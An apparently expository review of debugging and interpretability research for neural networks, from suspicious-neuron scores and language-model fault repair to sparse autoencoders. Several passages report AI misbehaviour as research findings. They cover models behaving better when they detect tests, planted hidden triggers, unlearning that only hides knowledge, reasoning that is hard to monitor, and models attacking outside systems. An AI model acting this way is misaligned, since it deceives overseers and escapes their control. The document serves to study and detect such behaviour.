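To test the scores, Eniser and colleagues slightly altered images that the network had classified correctly, raising the activations of the suspicious neurons. On one MNIST network, raising the activation of the neuron with the highest Ochiai score reduced accuracy on the altered images to 16%, compared with 59% for a randomly chosen neuron. Ochiai and Tarantula did significantly better than random choice on all six networks, but a third formula did so only on the MNIST networks.

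The experiment shows that suspicious neurons strongly influence the network's answers. It is weaker evidence that their weights are wrong, because a neuron can be influential and still work correctly. In the earlier example, where every lorry in the training data was labelled as a car, a neuron that responds only to lorries will be active on the failing inputs and hardly any others, so its score will be close to 1. The fault is in the labels, although changing the neuron's weights might hide it.

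### Language models as debuggers

Developers can also show the training program to a language model and ask what is wrong with it. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 with four other tools on 13 programs with artificial faults and nine with real ones. One of the four, Neuralint, checks a program against 23 rules without running it. The first 13 programs were DeepCrime mutants of three classifiers, each with one fault. The other nine came from Stack Overflow, and most had several faults. The table shows recall, the share of the faults in the known repair that a tool identified.

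| | Artificial faults | Real faults |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| DeepFD | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Neuralint | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| UMLAUT | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| DeepDiagnosis | 0.23 | 0.04 |

GPT-4 took about 15 seconds per program, while DeepFD needed over four minutes because it trains each program 20 times. GPT-4 gave six or seven suggestions per program, which makes high recall easier to reach. Its precision was only 0.36 on artificial faults and 0.42 on real ones, though no other tool did better. Its training data may also have included the Stack Overflow answers, but if so, this did not help enough for its results on the real faults to match those on the artificial ones.

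Many of the suggestions counted as wrong may have been reasonable. Kim and colleagues looked for other repairs by changing one setting at a time, training each new version ten times and keeping those that performed at least as well as the known repair. They searched for up to 48 hours per fault and found an average of 69 alternatives for the artificial faults and 28 for the real ones. When they compared each tool's suggestions with the most similar of these repairs, recall over all 22 faults rose from 0.31 to 0.61 for DeepFD and from 0.84 to 0.91 for GPT-4.

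For repair, the team used 21 artificial and nine real faults and measured how much of the lost performance each tool recovered:

improvement rate = (repaired − faulty) / (known repair − faulty)

One fault lowered the accuracy of a news classifier from 0.82 to 0.51, and GPT-4's version raised it to 0.81. That recovered 0.30 of the 0.31 lost, an improvement rate of 0.97. The median rate was 1.0 for GPT-4, 0.55 for random search over settings and 0.18 for AutoTrainer. GPT models produced significant improvements for 28 of the 30 faults, and random search did so for 17.

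These repairs required little diagnosis. The researchers planted seven faults in the news classifier, which lowered its accuracy to between 0.28 and 0.67. GPT-4's repaired version averaged 0.81 for every fault, apparently because GPT-4 proposed good settings for sorting news whatever the fault was. For artificial faults, the GPT models' repairs included on average only 18% of the changes in the known repair. Such repairs are fine for a developer who wants a working network, but they do not explain what went wrong.

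In one program with a real fault, no tool raised the accuracy above 13%, although the known repair raised it from 10% to 99%. That repair involved preparing the data differently, and the tools could change only settings such as the number of layers or the learning rate. The study also left out mutants with faulty training data, although developers in the survey by Humbatova and colleagues had found such faults especially troublesome. It tested only GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and current models would probably score higher.

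### What practitioners do

In *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, Zohra and Johnson (2025) interviewed people who maintain networks about their difficulties. The findings are preliminary, since they had interviewed only four so far, all academic researchers. The interviewees often traced bad outputs to badly formatted or inconsistent input data, and some still checked the shapes of their data by hand. They also had trouble with unstable training and biased predictions. One found that a network was bad at recognising names that sounded as if they came from a certain ethnic group, and responded by collecting more of those names and retraining.

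For debugging, the interviewees used tools that plot training curves, as well as print statements and their own scripts. One preferred to have ChatGPT write the code. Zohra and Johnson conclude that existing tools can show that something is wrong but often give little help in finding the cause. One interviewee wanted a tool that would suggest a lower learning rate or more data when the test loss keeps rising, which is close to what DeepDiagnosis attempts. Others doubted that a single automatic tool could handle changing data and tasks.

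There is better evidence about debugging the software that runs language models after training. *Ekka* (2026) examines 70 resolved bugs in this software. In 43.8% of the cases, the symptom was a drop in overall accuracy. About half of the silent errors came from the model's code or from low-level GPU routines, so the training data, the training program and the weights could all have been correct. Developers most often switched settings on and off or built a small example that reproduced the bug. In about half of the cases, they also compared the results with those from another program running the same model.

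### When several changes remove the same failure

Suppose a network classifies a photograph of a white lorry in snow as a ship. One developer adds 200 photographs of lorries in snow to the training data and retrains the network. A second lowers the learning rate and retrains, and a third reruns the unchanged training program with a new random seed. All three new networks classify the photograph correctly, so the cause of the original error remains unclear.

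The team can start by measuring how often each version of the program fails on this photograph. Suppose it trains each version 20 times, with these results:

| Version | Networks that misclassify the photograph |
|---|---|
| Unchanged program | 12 of 20 |
| Lower learning rate | 11 of 20 |
| 200 more photographs | 1 of 20 |

The developer who lowered the learning rate was lucky, because the unchanged program also gets the photograph right in 8 of 20 trainings. The network retrained with a new seed is usable, but the next retraining will probably bring the failure back. Only the extra photographs made a clear difference (p < 0.001). The team could train a version with 200 ordinary photographs instead, to check whether the snow mattered or just the amount of data. Training each version twenty times is practical for a small classifier but not for a large language model.

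If the lower learning rate had also reduced the failures to 1 in 20, the team could not have told from this experiment which repair corrected the cause, or whether there was a single cause. They would have had to choose between the repairs on other grounds, such as which one helps with other snowy scenes without lowering accuracy elsewhere. Kim and colleagues found many alternative repairs, which suggests that this situation is common.

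The old weights were certainly a cause of the wrong answer, since each of the changes works by producing different weights, but knowing this does not tell the team what to do differently next time. Whether the missing photographs were a fault depends on what the network was for. A team building a driving system for Norway should have included photographs of lorries in snow, but a team building one for Singapore could reasonably have left them out.

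## Finding wrong outputs compared with explaining model internals

In the last example, extra photographs stopped most retrained networks from classifying the white lorry as a ship. The team still doesn't know which calculation inside the old network caused the misclassification. Interpretability researchers try to answer questions of this kind.

A test produces an input and a verdict on the network's output for it, while an explanation is a claim about which internal computation produced the output. For the lorry, the claim might be that certain neurons in the fifth layer respond to large white areas and raise the score for "ship". *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, part of a review of safety research, describes the full version of this task, called reverse engineering. Researchers split the network into components, describe what each one computes, and check that the components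 have the effects described. They could set the suspected neurons to zero, for example. If the claim is right, the network should then stop calling white lorries ships, and its answers for red lorries should stay the same.

Checking whether a model's answer is right and explaining why the model gave it are separate tasks, and a researcher can do either without the other.

### Reading activations is not explaining them

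Some testing methods also use the network's activations or weights, but they explain little about how it works. A high surprise score shows only that the network's activations on an input are unusual compared with those on its training data. Post-training mutants are made by altering the network's weights, and killing one shows only that the test set is sensitive to that kind of change. Suspiciousness scores come closer to an explanation because they identify particular neurons, though they don't show what those neurons compute.

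Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, combine testing with a partial explanation. They take images that a ten-class classifier gets wrong and ask whether the fault lies in its encoder (here, all the layers except the last) or its head (the last layer). To decide, they use a linear formula to translate the encoder's output into the representation used by CLIP, a separate model trained on captioned images. If CLIP classifies the translation correctly, the encoder's output was probably good and the fault is in the head. If CLIP classifies the original image correctly but not the translation, the fault is probably in the encoder.

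About 60% of the ordinary misclassifications came from the head, while 90% of the adversarial ones came from the encoder. The method also shows which concepts the network handles badly, such as when it encodes a lorry closer to "ears" than to "metallic". These results depend on CLIP and on the accuracy of the translation. They identify the part of the network and the concept involved in an error, but not the computation that connects them to the wrong answer.

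| Method | What it reads or changes | What it returns | Labels needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy testing | Outputs | A verdict on each input | Yes |
| Uncertainty | Usually outputs | A score for each input | No |
| Surprise | Activations | A score for each input | No |
| Mutation testing | Data, training code or weights | A score for the test set | Usually |
| Suspicious neurons | Activations on passing and failing inputs | A ranking of neurons | Yes |
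| Comparison with CLIP | The encoder's output | A faulty part and the concepts involved | Yes |
| Reverse engineering | Activations and weights | A claim about a computation | Only to tell whether the output was wrong |

### The case for testing outputs

A network normally harms people through its outputs, so checking outputs tests what matters to those people. One objection is that outputs during a test may differ from outputs in use. Google DeepMind's December 2025 post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% in Anthropic's usual alignment tests, largely because the model had become better at detecting tests and behaved more ethically in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted from the model's activations a direction associated with recognising tests, the rate rose to about 8%.

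This is a good argument for tools that work on internals, but the 8% is still a count of bad outputs. Changing the activations made the test more informative but did not explain the behaviour. It may also have had side effects, and Google DeepMind calls telling these apart from the behaviour under study a core difficulty.

Another argument for testing is that people can check the results. If a network labels a clear photograph of a lorry as a ship, anyone can see the mistake. Labels can be wrong or disputed, as with the digit that could be a 4 or a 9, but a disagreement about what a picture shows is usually easier to settle than one about what a neuron does.

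Testing also doesn't require a theory of how the network works internally. A team can use the same test set on a network of any design, including one that another company runs. However, the result holds only for future inputs that resemble the test set, and repeating the same tests cannot show whether future inputs will resemble it.

### The case for explanation

Two networks can give the same output on every test and still compute it differently. Suppose w is 1 if a picture shows wheels and 0 if not, and r is 1 if it shows a road and 0 if not. Network A computes ReLU(w), network B computes ReLU(r), and each outputs "lorry" if its result exceeds 0.5. If every lorry picture in the test set shows both wheels and a road, and no other picture shows either, the networks give the same output on all of them. For a lorry in a snowy field, w is 1 and r is 0, so A outputs "lorry" and B does not. Someone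 who can read the two formulas will notice the difference without needing that picture.

In principle, a broader test set could include any input on which the networks disagree, and if they agree on every possible input, the difference between them seems harmless. But nobody can test every possible input, because even a small CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values with 256 settings each.

Unlearning methods train a model to forget dangerous facts, and testers judge them by how badly the model then answers questions about those facts. A model that hides the facts can score as low as one that has lost them, but an unusual prompt or further training might later bring the hidden facts back. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that had gone through unlearning on cybersecurity and found that most of the methods appeared to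 hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

An output can also be right for a bad reason. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions rules that forbid using protected characteristics in certain decisions. A lender that bases a decision on such a characteristic breaks the rule even if the decision is otherwise sensible. Where no such rule applies, a bad reason matters mainly because it will produce wrong outputs on other inputs, and testers can look for those.

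The remaining argument for explaining model internals is that a correct explanation would cover every input, while tests cover only the inputs that someone tried. But researchers also check their explanations on a limited set of inputs, so an explanation that fits all of them can fail on other inputs.

### Right answers from shortcuts

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Lee and colleagues recount studies from 2018 in which models could answer correctly after seeing only one of the two sentences, because popular datasets contained telltale patterns. Suppose that "nobody" appears mostly in contradictions. A model that relies on this word would answer as follows:

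| First sentence | Second sentence | Right answer | Shortcut answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crowd fills the square. | Nobody is in the square. | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| The square is empty. | Nobody is in the square. | Implied | Contradiction |

A test set of pairs like the first will never reveal the shortcut. If a defect is defined as a wrong output, the model has no defects on that test set. The second pair can expose the shortcut without anyone inspecting the model's internals, but only if a tester thinks to try it.

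Removing the first sentence is a less conclusive test. If the model still answers correctly, a shortcut is available, but the model may not use it when it has both sentences. Lee and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Srikanth and Rudinger, which found that models trained on both sentences do not necessarily rely on one-sentence shortcuts. Explaining how the model computes its answers on complete pairs could show whether it uses the shortcut. Lee and colleagues hope that such an explanation might also reveal shortcuts nobody has thought to test for, but they have not shown this.

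In their other example, a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio", which makes the doctor male. The translation is acceptable because Spanish requires a gender and the English sentence gives none. The model may have used the masculine as a default or associated doctors with men.

A tester can compare professions in otherwise identical sentences. If the model makes doctors male and nurses female, a masculine default cannot be the whole explanation. The comparison gives evidence of a pattern but doesn't show why the model produced "el" in a particular sentence.

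Suppose a researcher finds a neuron that causes the masculine form. In the simplified training data that Lee and colleagues imagine, all doctors are male and all males are doctors, so the neuron could represent either "doctor" or "male". Only the first interpretation implies that the model infers gender from profession. Sentences about a female doctor and a male teacher would distinguish the two, because a "doctor" neuron should be active on the first sentence and a "male" neuron on the second. The researcher therefore needs well-chosen inputs, just as a tester does.

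### A fault with a rare trigger

Suppose a model behaves normally except when its input contains a certain phrase, which occurs in one input in a million. A random test set of 10,000 inputs has about a 1% chance of containing the phrase, and a tester would need about three million inputs to raise that chance to 95%. Code coverage will not help, because a network has no separate branch for the phrase. An uncertainty ranking will not help either if the model gives the bad output with high confidence.

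Explaining a model's internals could have a clear advantage over testing when the model responds to a hidden trigger phrase, because the weights contain that response even if no test input contains the phrase. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of fine-tuned models, some with hidden triggers that researchers had planted, with the neurons of the original models. They looked at the text that activates a neuron and at what the neuron contributes to the output. This helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours from the weights.

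The comparison requires the original model, and a planted trigger may be easier to find than one that arose by accident. The auditor also has to confirm any suspicion by running the model on the suspected phrase. Using explanations to choose test inputs like this is probably the most practical way to combine the two approaches.

### Three standards for explanations

Lee and colleagues argue that interpretation could itself be a form of evaluation if its claims met three standards, each tied to a different use:

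- A falsifiable claim is one that a targeted experiment could prove wrong. Developers need this to repair a known failure, because they have to know whether they found its cause.
- A reproducible claim identifies the same mechanism in repeated analyses and on somewhat different inputs. Without this, an apparent shortcut behind a correct output could be noise.
- A predictive claim states what the network will do under new conditions, so that developers can look for failures nobody has seen yet.

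Theirs is a position paper. It contains no new experiments, and its verdicts on four families of methods are the authors' judgements:

| | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models first predict expert-chosen concepts and then derive the answer from them. In one study of knee X-rays, predictions improved significantly after experts corrected the predicted concepts. The method needs labels for every concept, and the concepts seldom transfer to other tasks. Attention maps show which parts of an input the network gives weight to. Probing trains a small classifier to read a property, such as gender, from the network's activations.

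Lee and colleagues consider the first two standards necessary but not sufficient for acting on an explanation, so they also rely on prediction. In the translation example, both interpretations of the neuron could be reproducible, and only testing their different predictions on new sentences would show which one justifies a repair. But accurate prediction alone is not an explanation. Uncertainty scores, for example, predict failures on new inputs quite well without identifying their causes.

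### How reliable are sparse autoencoder features?

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a list of activations as a longer list of numbers, most of which are zero. Each number fᵢ is the strength of one feature, and each feature has a direction dᵢ. Apart from a constant, the autoencoder learns to make

f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … ≈ a

where a is the original list of activations. For example, if two neurons have activations of 3 and 4, a single feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 5 reproduces them exactly. Researchers look at the inputs on which a feature is strong, give it a name such as "refusal", and sometimes add or subtract its direction to change the model's behaviour, which they call steering.

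The names given to features may not hold on other data. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which researchers found a refusal feature using chat conversations, but it failed to generalise when the same model processed web text. Steering is also uneven, because the same intervention can work on one input and fail or cause unintended changes on a similar one. Several features can also appear to control the same behaviour.

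Reproducibility is a problem even when the data stay the same. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes how to compare two autoencoders trained with different seeds by pairing their features one to one and measuring the cosine similarity of the paired directions. For example, the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) have a similarity of 0.6. Under the strictest rule, a feature counts as shared if the directions that detect features and the directions that reconstruct them both match it with the same partner, with both similarities above 0.7. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which only about 30% of features were shared between seeds.

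The features that differ between autoencoders may be the less important ones. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict the model's output. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. They also tended to reflect the same small group of dimensions, which each autoencoder divided up differently. This is a partial defence of the method, since a researcher could rely on the stable features, but it does not help if the explanation of a failure depends on an unstable one.

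Two features can have matching directions but different effects on a model's output. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports that some features with a similarity of almost exactly 1 had no causal effect. These made up 9% of the recovered features in an excellent autoencoder and up to 77% in a degraded one. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore recommends checking whether removing each of two matched features changes the output in the same way. In the image model DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed this check rose between layers 6 and 11.

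Simpler methods often match or outperform sparse autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reviews studies in which random features matched trained ones on several benchmarks, ordinary logistic regression was better at detecting properties of the input, and prompting was better than steering. Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion and reduced its work on sparse autoencoders. It still considers them useful for finding things researchers did not know to look for, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it has stored facts about.

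### Repairing "9.11 is bigger than 9.8"

*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) is a detailed attempt to explain and repair a known failure. The language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave 9.11 as bigger than 9.8 when prompted in a question-and-answer format, but gave the correct answer in a plainer format. Each of the model's 32 layers has an attention part, which uses 32 parallel units called heads to gather information from the rest of the text, and a second part that processes the result.

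Sandoval ran the model on the working prompt, saved its activations, and copied some of them into a run on the failing prompt:

- Copying whole layers produced gibberish.
- Copying only the output of the attention part corrected the answer in layer 10, but not in layer 9 or 11.
- Within layer 10, any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads were enough. Seven were too few, and odd-numbered heads never worked.
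- Copying in the other direction, from the failing prompt to the working one, produced the error.

The last result is good evidence that attention in layer 10 affects this answer, but the explanation for this effect has weaker support. Sandoval used a sparse autoencoder to argue that features for the prompt's format override features for comparing numbers, but acknowledges that the features' names are based on when they are active, not on causal tests.

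The scope is also very narrow. Sandoval tried five pairs of numbers, and the model clearly made the error on only two. The repair worked for 9.8 and 9.11 but failed for 10.9 and 10.11, although an appendix lists four successes out of five. The 1,000 successful runs add little evidence, because Sandoval ran the model at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable next token. Repeating a prompt should give practically the same result each time.

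Other details in the paper are inconsistent. The main text says the question-and-answer format always fails, but the appendix gives a prompt in that format as its example of one that always succeeds. Sandoval also reports testing every combination of up to 16 even heads 50 times each. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight heads from 16, so the eight-head combinations alone would take over 600,000 runs, but the paper gives its total as more than 3,000. The claim about even and odd heads needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

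Another drawback of the method as a practical repair is that it needs a run on a prompt that already gives the right answer, so a user could simply use that prompt.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) studies a more common problem, where a model suddenly switches into Chinese. A feature for Chinese grew stronger just before the switch. The researchers replaced the activations x at that point with x − λd, where d is the feature's direction and λ sets how much of it to remove. Larger values of λ reduced the switching more, while removing the feature for an unrelated language had almost no effect. This control could have refuted the claim that the Chinese feature contributes to the switch, but the result supports it. The experiment doesn't explain why the feature grew stronger.

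An explanation can also show that a model gave a wrong answer to a question it could answer correctly. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly. When the researchers added a statement that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Weakening one refusal feature brought it back to 93%. Comparing the outputs with and without the statement was enough to show that the model could answer the questions. The internal analysis added a mechanism, in which features that detect harm interacted with the refusal feature and reduced the model's attention to the correct option. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary. The wrong answers count as failures only if the developers did not want the model to withhold the information in this way.

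### How interpretability researchers see their progress

In its December 2025 post, Google DeepMind said that it was disappointed with the progress of ambitious reverse engineering, including its own, and that a nearly complete account of a network still seemed far out of reach. One obstacle is that when a researcher disables a component, the network can compensate, so the output may hardly change even though the component normally matters. Disabling components is the most natural way to check an explanation, but the results can therefore be misleading.

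The team now judges its methods by performance on concrete tasks and tries the simplest method first. In one task, which resembles mutation testing, researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to discover it. Because the researchers know the goal, they can easily measure success, but a planted goal may differ from one that arises in ordinary training, just as mutants may differ from real faults.

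Some researchers are more optimistic about understanding networks directly. In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues for the working hypothesis that most neurons are understandable without a sparse autoencoder. Cammarata thinks early image networks seemed so hard to understand mainly because of their design and weak tools, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer of an improved version are easy to interpret. Shone and Dunlap offer some support from language models, where single neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels. Even if the hypothesis is right, a researcher who understands each neuron still has to work out how thousands of them combine to produce a particular wrong answer.

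*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents another recent approach, which trains one language model to describe an activation in ordinary English and a second to reconstruct the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed that the model's activations sometimes indicated it was in a test when its output did not mention this. The researchers supported these findings with other methods. On a benchmark for investigating a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents with these descriptions did better than agents without them.

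The training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than faithful explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that the descriptions can identify an activation without explaining it. For the white lorry, "a large white vehicle in snow, probably a ship" might be enough to reconstruct the activation, but a developer could not learn from it which computation led to "ship". The paper also points out that both models start their training on Claude-written summaries of the preceding text, so a description may sound plausible partly because it resembles a summary of the input.

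On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change of direction similar to Google DeepMind's. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks and now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey's reasons mostly concern the limits of judging models by what they write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read a model's activations directly. Anthropic also needs to investigate real incidents, such as those in which its models attacked outside computer systems,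 and the cause is often unclear from the outputs alone.
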